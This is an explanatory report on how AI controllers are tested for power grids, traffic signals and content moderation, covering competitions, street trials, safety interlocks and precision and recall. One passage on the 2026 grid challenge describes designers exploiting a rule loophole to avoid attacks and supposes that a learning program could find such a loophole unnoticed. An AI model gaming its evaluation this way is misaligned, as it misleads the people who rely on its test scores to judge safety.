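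Each week was scored from −100 for an immediate blackout, through 0 for matching the result of doing nothing, to 80 for completing the week, with up to 20 more points for cutting operating costs. A team from Baidu, the Chinese internet company, won both tracks, averaging 59.26 against the opponent and 51.06 on the unfamiliar mixes. An older rule-based program scored about 25. Both winning averages were well below 80, so even the best entry could not reliably complete a week at reasonable cost.

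The winning methods changed from year to year. The 2019 winner, working on a grid with 14 substations, learned first by imitating example decisions and then by reinforcement learning, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) concluded that such control was feasible but still far from optimal. Baidu's team trained its policy with an evolutionary method, which keeps and varies the candidates that perform best. The 2022 winner adapted AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through future moves.

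All of the top ten entries in both tracks of the 2020 competition simulated possible actions before choosing one, because an action that relieves one line may overload another several steps later. A controller that reacts only to the current state cannot test for this before it acts. Winners also set a threshold below which the controller leaves the grid alone, since an unnecessary action can do harm.

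### Tests from 2025 and 2026

On the small grid with 14 substations, learning controllers now come close to a perfect score. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) compared several of them on runs of 8,064 steps, or four weeks. With no controller, the grid kept running for 10.5% of the steps on average. One basic learning method did much worse, lasting only 1.1% of the steps, or about seven hours. The best reactive controller reached 91.80%, and a controller in the style of AlphaZero reached 98.43%. These figures are somewhat inflated because they average the best point in each of four training runs.

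The best version learned from the simplest reward, a signal of whether the grid had survived. It isn't clear how much the learning contributed, because a version that searched through simulated futures without learned guidance kept the grid running for 7,220 steps, about 90% of the total, compared with 93% for the standard version, which had guidance.

Unexpected failures are much harder to handle, even on this small grid. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), one pair of cooperating controllers survived for 7,511 steps on average in ordinary conditions, about 26 days. When an opponent disconnected lines, the same design lasted 1,122 steps, less than four days, and no other design in the comparison lasted longer. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) tested a reactive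 learning method against an opponent in 12 settings. The method completed no runs and survived for about 5% of the steps in every setting.

The strongest result on a larger grid comes from a controller that chooses its actions by simulation rather than learning. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes the controller, which competed in a 2026 challenge on a grid with 118 buses (connection points), 186 lines and 62 generators. At each step it gathers possible actions from a stored library, quick estimates based on distribution factors and an optimisation program. It then simulates the leading candidates over the next ten minutes and chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost. In the final test it completed 189 of 208 weeks that its designers had never seen. It took less than 0.77 seconds to decide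 in 99% of cases, which is fast enough for five-minute steps.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues also tried learned components in earlier versions. A learned program that suggested extra actions brought no detectable gain, and a learned ranking of actions only matched the hand-designed one. A policy that chose actions directly performed worse after training than before. The researchers caution that these results apply to the models they tried and not to learning in general. Still, these results and the search results on the small grid suggest that simulating before acting has contributed more than learning.

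The 189 completed weeks are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. In this challenge an opponent could attack 22 lines in three regions, but the rules cancelled an attack if any of a region's attackable lines was already out of service. The designers exploited this by deliberately keeping one line open in each region. They then measured the effect in 764 separate runs on their own computers:

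| Controller | Weeks completed, out of 764 | Attacks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 | 62 |
| Without opening lines in advance | 679 | 2,378 |
| Doing nothing | 152 | 1,226 |
| Only reconnecting lines | 92 | 3,513 |

The full controller faced an attack in fewer than one week in ten, so its score is weak evidence of how well it handles one. The second row is more informative because the controller without the trick faced about three attacks a week and still completed 89% of the weeks. On a real grid, an open line would not protect a region from a storm, and it would leave less spare capacity for the next failure. Krame Kadurha and colleagues explain all of this. A learning program could find a similar loophole by trial and error, and its designers might not notice.

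### Checking an action before it takes effect

Training cannot rule out a dangerous action, so designers can add a checker that simulates each proposed action on the current state of the grid and compares the result with every limit. To enforce the N-1 criterion, the checker repeats the simulation with each component removed in turn. It blocks the action if any result breaks a limit. Because the checker examines only the action, the proposal can come from a neural network, a fixed rule or a language model.

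A program that controls a grid poorly by itself can still supply useful proposals to a controller that simulates them before acting. The optimisation program inside the 2026 controller completed only 70 of the 764 weeks alone, mostly because its instructions eventually required changes that the generators could not make. But when Krame Kadurha and colleagues removed it from their full controller, completions fell from 706 to 631. These results do not isolate the value of checking proposals, because the full controller has many other parts.

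Blocking an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. On this grid, doing nothing failed in four weeks out of five, so a checker that only blocks actions could let an overload spread. It needs a fallback, such as a stored emergency action that has also passed the simulation, or an alarm to an operator with enough time to respond.

A checker is an interlock only if it is separate from the controller and covers every action. The 2026 controller's simulations meet neither condition. They are part of the same program, and the controller opens its chosen lines without first simulating the result whenever the grid's loading is below a threshold. Its designers acknowledge that it may do this when it is unsafe. The simulations also ignore unannounced failures, so they are a weaker test than the N-1 criterion.

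Even a separate checker can approve a dangerous action if its model of the grid is wrong. Suppose the model contains three identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, and the controller proposes to send 180 MW over them. The checker calculates that each line will carry 60 MW, or 90 MW if one of them fails, and approves the action. But a maintenance crew has already disconnected one of the lines, and the model does not include this change. The other two lines can carry 90 MW each, but if either fails, the last one must carry 180 MW, which is 80 MW over its limit.

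A program that compares predictions with measurements after every action could detect an error of this sort, because the checker predicted 60 MW on each line and the meters show 90. The program could then stop further automatic switching. Smaller errors require a margin. If predicted flows may be wrong by 5 MW, the checker should reject any action that it predicts will put more than 95 MW on a line. Neither remedy helps much if the error involves something the grid rarely uses, such as a relay setting that matters only during a severe disturbance.

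Outdated models occur in practice, even in competitions. On the challenge's own computers, the 2026 controller calculated its distribution factors from the grid's original layout and did not update them after switching. A full simulation of the proposed actions gave it some protection. Checkers that use learned models to save time would need particular care. *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (2025) reports on a competition for fast learned simulators of power grids. The judges scored accuracy, compliance with physical laws, and performance in unfamiliar conditions. Performance in unfamiliar conditions matters most for such checkers, because a grid is least like the simulator's training data in an emergency.

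The worst arrangement would be to train a controller and check its actions in the same simulator. If the simulator overstates a line's capacity, training will reward the controller for using capacity the line doesn't have, and the check will pass those actions.

### What grid operators use AI for

The tools that American grid operators describe are far from this kind of control. In August 2025 ERCOT reported using two machine-learning tools to make forecasts up to a week ahead, one for how much energy batteries in Texas hold and one for the demand of large flexible customers. A third tool, then in development, would find errors in market prices. ERCOT's existing rule-based checks had missed some of these errors for more than six months. All three tools are meant to inform staff, not to operate equipment.

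ERCOT listed uses closer to control only as possibilities. Its calculation of secure generator output is so slow that it has to limit what it studies in real time, and machine learning might speed up the calculation. ERCOT also suggested that language models could recommend emergency measures to operators, but warned that they are not adapted to physical principles and lack safety guardrails. The obstacles it named include incomplete data and staff with little training in machine learning. It also has to follow the security standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), whose definitions may need revision before ERCOT can run such tools on cloud computers.

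PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, has experimented more widely and abandoned several projects. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a learned forecast of power exchanges with neighbouring grids that performed very well in tests. PJM dropped it because nobody had the job of maintaining it. Such models need maintenance because the conditions they learned from can change. During the pandemic restrictions of spring 2020, for example, weekday peak demand in PJM's area fell by an average of 10.4%.

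PJM reserved two critical tasks for people. One is deciding from the text of outage requests whether new equipment is about to enter service. Staff found the manual process slow and prone to error. A learned classifier gave promising results but required different preparation for each company's requests, and PJM kept the manual process.

The other task is choosing which customers to disconnect in an emergency. In 2022 a derecho, a long-lived and violent windstorm, left PJM with 16 transmission lines or other components out of service and 10 further possible failures to guard against. Its tools and procedures were designed for one failure that overloads one line. PJM had to direct the utility American Electric Power to disconnect customers in advance so that another failure would not start a cascade. Researchers later developed a method that calculates the smallest sufficient cut and uses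 machine learning to suggest which local lines to disconnect. The method passed its tests, but PJM concluded in internal discussion that an operator would still have to verify each plan. The general reason, according to Walter and colleagues, is that models may be applied to situations their training did not cover.

Researchers have studied closed-loop control, in which a learned policy would act without approval, since at least 2019. That year, in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Diao, Wang and colleagues trained a program called Grid Mind to control voltage and tested it in tens of thousands of scenarios on a simulated grid with only 14 buses. Success in that simulation is far from showing that such a program would work in a control room like PJM's.

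### What simulation can establish about rare events

A single simulated blackout is enough to show that a controller can fail, provided the simulated conditions could really occur. Researchers can also run two controllers through the same simulated grid failures to compare their performance.

Showing that failures are rare is much harder. If a controller has a chance *p* of failing in any week, its chance of completing *n* independent weeks without failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% shows that after *n* weeks without failure, one can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*. Even if the 2026 controller had completed all 208 test weeks, the result would have been consistent with an average of one failure every 69 weeks. It failed in 19 of them. No utility would accept that rate, but it does not apply to a real grid, because the challenge deliberately imposes frequent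 attacks and gives the controller no human help.

To support a claim of less than one failure per century, a controller would need about 15,600 simulated weeks without a failure. At the speed that Krame Kadurha and colleagues report, their controller could make its decisions for that many weeks in about 15 days. A more serious difficulty than computing time is that the calculation is valid only if the simulated weeks are a fair sample of real ones.

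Simulation tests are least representative of the failures that matter most, those in which many lines go out at once. The opponent in the 2026 challenge attacks each region on a separate random schedule, whereas a storm damages many lines together. PJM had 16 outages during one storm. If 16 lines each had an independent 1% chance of being out of service in a given hour, the chance of all 16 being out together would be 1 in 10^32, so a simulator that treats failures as independent will practically never produce such a case.

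Researchers can avoid this problem by starting each simulation with the storm, disconnecting the same 16 components thousands of times in different orders and at different levels of demand, and measuring how often the controller prevents a cascade. This gives the chance of failure if such a storm happens. To find the overall risk, they must multiply it by the chance of the storm, which they have to estimate from weather and outage records. Those records include few of the worst events, and they become less reliable for predicting future storms and outages as the climate changes and new kinds of power station are built.

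Simulations leave out some dangers. Simulators that calculate steady power flows every five minutes miss the seconds in which frequency or voltage can collapse. Most tests also give one controller command of the whole grid, although PJM had to work through another company during the storm. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with several controllers for this reason. A relay with the wrong setting or a stuck switch will appear in a test only if someone thought to include it, so investigations of real blackouts remain an important source of new test cases.

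A utility could also run a learned controller on live data without letting it act, and compare its proposals with the operators' decisions. This would reveal bad data and outdated models that simulation tests miss. The trial could not show how the grid would have responded to the controller's actions, and even years of testing might not include a severe storm.

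## Street trials of adaptive traffic signals

Unlike a utility with its power lines, a city can test a new controller on real streets, because a poor decision usually does little harm and engineers can quickly restore the old timings. The results do not depend on a simulator's accuracy. But most trials cover few junctions, and the controller's developers often measure the results themselves.

### Cycle, split and offset

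The *cycle length* is the time a signal takes to serve every approach once. The *split* is the division of green time among the approaches. If a 90-second cycle includes two changes of 5 seconds each, 80 seconds of green remain, and an engineer might give 50 to the main road and 30 to the side road. The *offset* is the delay between the start of the cycle at one junction and the start at the next. For traffic in one direction, *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) gives it as

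offset = length of road between the junctions / expected speed

At 25 miles per hour, or about 37 feet per second, a car covers 380 feet in roughly 10 seconds. If the second signal turns green 10 seconds after the first, drivers meet a *green wave* and pass both without stopping. *Large-Scale Traffic Signal Offset Optimization* (2019) notes that the signals must share a cycle length, or they drift out of step. The wave can also waste green time for traffic going the other way. A driver who leaves the second signal as it turns green reaches the first one 20 seconds into its green, so cars coming from the second signal can't use those 20 seconds.

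### Four ways to choose the timing

Engineers set a fixed plan's cycle, splits and offsets in advance from past traffic counts, and often use different plans for different hours. Actuated control, which uses detectors and rules to lengthen or end a green light, is more common in practice, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026).

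SCOOT, from Britain, and SCATS, from Sydney, are adaptive systems that keep adjusting the plan itself. *FairSCOSCA* (2026) describes a controller in the same style, with rules that an engineer can still read. It uses the *degree of saturation*, roughly the share of a green's capacity that traffic uses. After each cycle, the controller compares the busiest lane of each phase and adjusts the split. It sets the cycle length from the most saturated lane in the network and chooses offsets that form green waves.

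Surtrac, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, plans a schedule instead of adjusting a cycle, and it uses no reinforcement learning. *SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) explains how a computer at each junction groups the approaching vehicles into clusters. The program treats each cluster as a job and the junction as a machine that can do one job at a time, then searches for the order with the least total delay over the next 120 seconds. If two partial schedules have served the same clusters and end on the same green, it keeps only the one with less delay, which makes the search fast enough to repeat every second. The computer also sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the vehicles heading their way, so they can plan for cars that have not yet reached their own detectors.

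Reinforcement learning replaces the search with a learned policy, usually trained in simulation. In a typical design by Wang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *A Parallel Hybrid Action Space Reinforcement Learning Model*, the controller receives each lane's queue length and the number of vehicles in each 100-metre stretch up to 400 metres away. It chooses the next green and its duration. The reward is

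*R* = −(sum of the queue lengths on all incoming lanes)

### The conflict monitor

A planning or learning program normally only requests greens. Surtrac, for example, sends its requests to an ordinary signal controller, which still enforces the minimum and maximum greens and the changes between them. Behind that controller stands the *conflict monitor*, a separate device with a table of the movements that may be green together. For a simple crossroads, where turning drivers give way to people on foot, the table might look like this:

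| | Main road traffic | Side road traffic | Walk across main road | Walk across side road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road traffic | – | No | No | Yes |
| Side road traffic | No | – | Yes | No |
| Walk across main road | No | Yes | – | Yes |
| Walk across side road | Yes | No | Yes | – |

The monitor reads the voltage on the lamp circuits, so it checks what the signals show rather than what the controller commanded. If two conflicting signals stay green together for about half a second, the monitor overrides the controller. American signals then flash, and British ones go dark. They normally stay that way until a technician finds the fault.

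This arrangement is a true interlock. Technicians can test it completely because a 16-channel monitor has only 120 pairs of channels to check, whereas the range of traffic conditions a learned controller might encounter is practically unlimited. The protection fails only if the table is wrong or the monitor is faulty.

The monitor cannot stop a driver from running a red light or turning into a pedestrian who has right of way. It also does not track waiting times, and a side road could stay red for an hour without producing a forbidden pair.

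### Twenty cars against one

Suppose a controller looks 120 seconds ahead and chooses the timing with the least total waiting. A steady stream keeps about twenty cars near the junction on the main road, and one car waits on the side road. To serve that car, the controller must stop the main road for about 15 seconds, made up of a 5-second change, 5 seconds of green for the side road and another 5-second change. The two options cost

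serve the side road: 20 × 15 + 1 × 5 = 305 vehicle-seconds

keep the main road green: 1 × 120 = 120 vehicle-seconds

The controller keeps the main road green. A second later it repeats the comparison with the same numbers, so the driver on the side road never gets a green. The driver's wait so far makes no difference, because the sum counts the two-hundredth second of waiting the same as the first. If two more cars joined the queue, keeping the main road green would result in 360 vehicle-seconds of waiting, compared with 315 for serving the side road, so the controller would switch and all three cars could go.

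A learning controller can reach the same result because it gives less weight to later delays. If the weight falls by 1% each second, an endless wait by one car counts as only 100 vehicle-seconds.

A maximum red time, such as 90 seconds, solves the problem by forcing the controller to serve the side road, although total waiting rises. A maximum green, such as the one in *FairSCOSCA*, does much the same. Engineers could also change what the controller minimises. If it minimised the sum of the squared waiting times, the total would be 20 × 15² + 5² = 4,525 for serving the side road and 120² = 14,400 for not serving it, so the car would go at once. However, squaring the times is a judgement about fairness, and traffic measurements cannot show that it is the right one.

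Optimizing one measure can also worsen another. *Traffic Co-Simulation Framework Empowered by Infrastructure Camera Sensing and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewarded learning controllers for shorter waits in heavy simulated traffic. The controllers reduced waiting compared with fixed timings but increased the total time drivers lost, because vehicles had to stop and start more often.

### Surtrac in Pittsburgh

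The first Surtrac pilot covered nine junctions in East Liberty, a Pittsburgh neighbourhood where three major roads form a triangular grid. Eight had actuated signals with coordinated rush-hour plans from early 2011, and the ninth had a single fixed plan. Smith and colleagues recorded GPS traces of drives along the 12 busiest routes, in March 2012 under the old control and in June 2012 under Surtrac. They made 13 sets of drives under each system, three in each of four periods of the day and one on a busy Friday.

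Weighted by traffic volume, travel time fell by 26%, stops by 31% and waiting time by 41%. The reported 21% fall in emissions comes from a fuel-consumption model, not exhaust measurements. At midday 11 of the 12 routes improved, but in each of the other three periods four routes got worse on at least some measures.

Surtrac's developers ran this trial themselves and compared March with June, so seasonal differences could have affected the results. Traffic was about 5% heavier in June, which should have made Surtrac's task harder, and the gains are probably too large for the season to explain entirely. The gains also depend on how good the old timings were. Three of the four routes that got worse in the morning rush followed the same ring road, which Smith and colleagues suspect the old plan had favoured.

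Surtrac later ran on a Pittsburgh corridor of 23 junctions, where evaluators collected data with the system on and off. With it on, drivers stopped less often and their travel times were more predictable. Changes in speed varied by street, direction and hour, and midday traffic on one street slowed significantly. These mixed results are probably a better guide to what another city can expect than the pilot's averages. The US Department of Transportation's page on Surtrac's expansion to 50 junctions repeats the developer's pilot figures of 40% less waiting and 20% lower emissions, so it does not provide a second measurement.

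### Google's Green Light

Green Light, a Google project, recommends changes to existing signal plans but does not control the signals. It uses AI and driving data from Google Maps to model traffic at a junction, then suggests changes such as moving a few seconds of green time or aligning neighbouring signals. City engineers decide whether to apply each change. Google (2025) reported in May 2025 that the project covered 114 junctions in Boston, was running in 18 cities, and could cut stops by up to 30% and emissions at junctions by up to 10%.

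"Up to" indicates the highest results, not the average. According to footnotes in Google's *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI*, the figure for stops comes from early data in Google's own before-and-after analysis of tests in 2022 and 2023, and the emissions figure is modelled. In 2025 Google still called them early numbers. The City of Boston presents the same figures in Google's words. Veja's *Google leva IA aos semáforos de São Paulo para tentar reduzir trânsito* repeats them and adds an estimated 9% fuel saving at 83 junctions elsewhere in Brazil.

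Engineers seem to find the recommendations useful. In *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, a spokesperson for Seattle's transport department told Scientific American that the recommendations were specific and had identified bottlenecks. This suggests practical value but gives little evidence of how large the gain is. Counting stops also doesn't measure how long each one lasts, and driving data doesn't include pedestrians.

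### Reinforcement learning on public roads

By 2022, the British company VivaCity had tested signal controllers based on reinforcement learning in Greater Manchester. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local government digital programme, says these trials covered 15 junctions over four years and ended with a 23% cut in journey times at one junction in Salford in 2021. Yet *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022) said that no city had ever deployed such a controller, and *GuideLight* (2024) repeated the claim.

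VivaCity reports larger improvements in Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*. In simulation, its controller cut average waiting by 45% across six junctions compared with vehicle-actuated signals. In early street results, journeys on key routes were 30% shorter.

The most informative VivaCity trial took place in Cambridge, because it compared the learned controller with a stronger existing system. The signals there used MOVA, a British program that optimises a junction by fixed rules, and engineers had recently recalibrated it. Journey times for motor traffic were similar under the two systems. Connecting Cambridgeshire's *Smart Signals Pilot presentation 21 July 2021* (2021) shows that the planners also meant to measure waiting times for cyclists and pedestrians and journey times for buses. The programme later reported significant benefits for walking and cycling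 but gave no figures. VivaCity says that an outside evaluator compared the two systems, but the findings it lists concern the accuracy of its sensors, not delay.

These results suggest that a learned controller helps most where the existing signals are poorly tuned. If so, a city could get some of the benefit by retuning those signals. The results come from different junctions, so they do not show that one controller's advantage shrank over time.

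Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Traffic-R1* that a small language model controls the signals at ten junctions in an unnamed Chinese city, used by more than 55,000 drivers a day. They trained it on decisions by human traffic experts and then with reinforcement learning in simulation. In a six-week comparison with manual control, the average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3, or 9.3%, and the longest from 50.3 to 48.1. Operators' working hours fell by about three quarters, which may matter more to the city than the shorter queues. The developers took these measurements themselves, and they acknowledge that they could not collect drivers' reactions or analyse instability caused by the model's hallucinations (false outputs presented as fact) across large-scale traffic.

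The largest of these deployments of reinforcement learning controls speed-limit signs instead of traffic lights. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 learned controllers on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, which made about 35 million decisions in six months from March 2024. It reports that the response to unexpected congestion came 75% sooner. The trial shows that a policy trained in simulation can run on a public road for months. But a motorway has no crossing traffic or pedestrians, so the trial offers little guidance on how traffic lights should divide green time.

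Newer claims about AI signals are harder to judge. The US Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports that a controller installed at one junction in August 2025 cut time in traffic by about 30%. The controller simulates traffic up to ten times a second and picks the best of the permitted signal plans. The entry gives a total saving of 91 hours but no comparison period. Inc. Russia reports that the Tees Valley authority in northern England credits a predictive system with saving 5,000 hours of delay in 12 months at six junctions, including 2,780 hours at one junction. If 20,000 vehicles a day used that junction, the saving would be about 1.4 seconds per vehicle.

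Cities could run much better trials at little cost. Surtrac stores its settings separately from the old ones, so a junction can easily switch back to them. A city could choose at random each day whether to run Surtrac or the old controller, and have someone other than the supplier measure the delay. If average delay normally varies by about 10% from day to day, 20 days under each controller would be enough to detect a difference of about 6%. This design would remove most of the doubt about whether seasons, roadworks or school holidays had affected the results.

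### Why gains shrink on the street

Much of the difference between simulated and real gains comes from the choice of baseline. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), a learned controller cut simulated queues by 46.3% compared with fixed timings, but by 34.4% compared with actuated signals. The gap was far wider on one set of simulated traffic from the Chinese city of Jinan, where the language model of Zou and colleagues cut average travel time by 40% compared with a fixed plan, but by only 1.5% compared with max-pressure. Max-pressure is a simple rule that compares the queues before and after the junction and favours the movement with the largest difference.

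Learned controllers may also fail when traffic differs from their training. *Back to Basics* (2021) found that they tend to overfit, learning the details of a particular hour's traffic instead of general patterns. Traffic varies a good deal between hours. At one junction, the same fixed plan gave an average travel time of 440 seconds in one data set and 632 in another. Zou and colleagues trained five earlier reinforcement-learning methods on one simulated road network and tested them on the Jinan network without retraining. All five did worse than max-pressure, and three did worse than the fixed plan. Zou and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, so they were not neutral judges, but *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) also names unfamiliar demand and new networks as key challenges.

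Real detectors fail more often than simulated ones. Chen and colleagues list uncertain detection and unreliable communications among the obstacles to deployment. If a camera fails and reports no vehicles, a learned controller may treat a full lane as empty and never give it a green light. Surtrac has a partial remedy. When a junction briefly loses contact with a neighbour, say for less than 20 seconds, it can keep using recent data. After that, it estimates arrivals from the flow at its own stop line, because otherwise it would gradually stop serving the road from that neighbour.

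Many simulations leave out the time pedestrians need to cross. At 3.5 feet per second, a person needs 20 seconds to cross a 70-foot road, and the walk signal beforehand may add 7 more. In the example with twenty cars, a pedestrian crossing the main road would stop its traffic for about 37 seconds instead of 15. The controller of Wang and colleagues receives only vehicle counts, so it cannot account for how long pedestrians wait. Cyclists have a similar problem where detectors miss them or count them as cars.

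A faster route attracts drivers from parallel streets, and the extra traffic offsets some of the time saved. A controller can also shorten queues inside the trial area by holding cars at its edge, where nobody measures the delay. The 5% rise in traffic during the East Liberty pilot might reflect the season or drivers attracted by shorter journeys, and it is impossible to tell which from counts within the area alone.

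### Who waits and who crashes

Average delay can fall even when some drivers wait much longer. If 1,000 drivers on a main road each save 10 seconds and 50 on a side road each wait a minute longer, the average driver saves nearly 7 seconds. Yet the people on the side road may face the longer wait on every trip. Trials seldom report delay by neighbourhood, so most cannot show whether faster commuter routes mean longer waits for the residents beside them. Counting vehicles instead of people can also hide delays, because a bus with 40 passengers counts the same as a car with one.

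Some cities set traffic signals to favour a particular group. San Jose says that AI-controlled signal priority made its bus routes 20% faster, according to Fast Company's *San Jose just made its buses 20% faster*. A full evaluation would also measure the delay to everyone held at signals to let those buses through. Most signal controllers make pedestrians wait. In a trial at 18 crossings that began in May 2021, Transport for London instead used a simple rule that kept the signal green for pedestrians until a detector registered an approaching vehicle. Journeys on foot became quicker and more people obeyed the red signal, with virtually no effect on traffic.

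Crashes are too rare for most trials to show whether adaptive signals affect them. If nine junctions have four crashes a year each, there will be about nine crashes in total during a three-month trial, and chance alone could easily make that six or twelve. The Nashville deployment was large enough for Zhang and colleagues to report a 26% fall in the crash rate, but they call the data preliminary.

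Signals can also be designed mainly for safety, even if this delays some drivers. *Some US cities have begun rewarding careful drivers with fewer red lights* (McMurray, 2026) describes signals in Albuquerque and Portland, Oregon, that stay red until a vehicle approaches and turn green much sooner for drivers within the speed limit. Albuquerque credits them with a dramatic fall in crashes and injuries along one busy stretch of road. At Portland's first test junction, where the signals operate late at night, the average speed fell from 39 miles per hour to the limit of 30, a change that would have appeared as a loss in a trial that measured only travel time.

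## Accuracy tests of automated content moderation

Accuracy tests compare the moderation software's decisions with human labels, because no instrument can measure whether a post is hateful in the way a timer measures the delay at a traffic signal. The result therefore depends on which posts the researchers choose and who labels them, as well as on the software.

### From upload to decision

Platforms can first run the checks that need the least computation. A program computes a short code, or *hash*, from each uploaded file and looks it up in a list of hashes of known forbidden files. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which barely change when someone resizes or compresses an image. Matching follows fixed rules and cannot detect a forbidden image that nobody has listed.

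Keyword filters also follow fixed rules, and they make crude mistakes. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) describes a Reddit comment that a filter removed because the word "entrenched" contains "tren", a string on its list for a banned topic.

The classifier, trained on posts that people labelled, scores new material, often on a scale from 0 to 1. Staff can set a different threshold for each action. For example, the platform might remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.8 and 0.95 to a reviewer, and reduce the reach of those between 0.6 and 0.8.

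A language model can instead read the platform's written policy together with the post and return a decision. Staff can change a rule by rewriting a paragraph, without retraining the model. But the policies are long. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counts 3,014 words for the social network Bluesky and 26,298 for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, language models took over roughly half of Meta's human review requests in 2025.

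### The effect of rarity

Suppose 10,000 of 1,000,000 posts break a rule. At a lenient threshold, a classifier catches 95% of the violations and wrongly marks 2% of the other posts. At a strict threshold, it catches 70% and wrongly marks 0.1%. In the combined arrangement, shown in the last column of the table, the software removes posts that pass the strict threshold, and people review those that pass only the lenient one.

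| | Lenient | Strict | Strict, plus human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 9,500 | 7,000 | 9,500 |
| Harmless posts removed | 19,800 | 990 | 990 |
| Violations left up | 500 | 3,000 | 500 |
| Posts for people to review | 0 | 0 | 21,310 |
| Precision | 32% | 88% | 91% |

*Precision* is the share of marked posts that really are violations, and *recall* is the share of violations that the software catches. The lenient classifier has excellent recall and wrongly removes only 2% of the 990,000 harmless posts, but those 19,800 posts make up two thirds of everything it removes. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The lenient classifier is right about 98% of posts, while a program that never removed anything would be right about 99%.

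The last column is calculated as if reviewers made no mistakes. If they removed 5% of the harmless posts they saw, they would add about 940 wrongful removals, nearly doubling the total.

The general formula is

precision = *rp* / [*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

where *r* is the recall, *f* the share of harmless posts wrongly marked and *p* the share of all posts that break the rule. On a test set in which half the posts are violations, the lenient classifier would have a precision of 98%. If only 0.29% of posts were violations, its precision would be 12%.

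Published tests often use samples in which violations are common. *Moderating Harm* (2025) tested three commercial language models on YouTube comments. Claude had the highest precision, 92%, with a recall of 72%, and it wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless comments. These figures imply that about a quarter of the comments were harmful. If only 1% had been harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 25%.

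### Tests on ordinary posts

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent test, which used a sample of 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. The sample covered eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet under Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

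No threshold on any classifier gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, a much newer language model working from a short definition of hate speech, reached high recall only with very low precision. The most common false positives were swearing and insults that did not target a protected group. Others were tweets that quoted hate speech to discuss it.

Tonneau and colleagues found that the accuracy of hate speech classifiers differed widely by language. They measured average precision, which is 1 if every hateful tweet ranks above every other tweet and close to zero if the ranking is random. Google's Perspective API was the best classifier in every language, scoring 0.31 in French, 0.28 in Spanish, 0.11 in English, 0.08 in Arabic and 0.02 in Turkish. Part of the gap may reflect how rare hateful tweets are in each language, since rarity also lowers average precision. Among the people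 who labelled the tweets, Turkish speakers agreed with each other most and Spanish speakers least, so disagreement over labels does not explain the gap.

Majumdar and colleagues tested newer models on Bluesky posts, many with images, and gave the models the site's policy and detailed labelling rules. Two of the researchers labelled each post and a third settled disagreements. In one random sample of 1,000 posts, 2.7% broke a rule. Another sample contained 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderation service had already labelled as violations, and the researchers agreed with the service on 83.7% of these posts.

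| System | Random posts: precision | Random posts: recall | Already labelled: precision | Already labelled: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 88% | 97% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 44% | 62% | 88% | 96% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 87% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 87% | 98% |
| Bluesky's own service | 100% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

(The 100% recall in the last row is automatic, because the researchers chose those posts from the ones Bluesky had labelled.)

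The models look much better on the posts Bluesky had already labelled, mostly because violations were so common there. The figures imply that Gemini wrongly marked about 1.5% of the harmless posts in the random sample and about two thirds of those in the labelled sample, where even the harmless posts resembled violations. Its precision was still higher in the labelled sample because so few of those posts were harmless. Recall does not depend on how common violations are, and presumably differed because Bluesky's service had caught the more obvious ones.

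In the random sample, Bluesky's service wrongly marked no posts but missed most violations. The language models caught several times as many violations but wrongly marked far more posts. Which is better depends on what happens to a marked post, since a warning label harms an innocent author less than a removal does. That sample contained only about 27 violations, so catching or missing one changes recall by nearly four percentage points.

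When the models received only the names and short descriptions of the violations, they flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number they flagged. Llama Guard, a specialised safety model, did worse than the general model it was built from, even when it had the full policy.

### Differences between groups

Earlier research found that classifiers associated abuse with the names of minority groups, features of African American English and reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves, often with affection or pride. Newer systems show at least part of this pattern.

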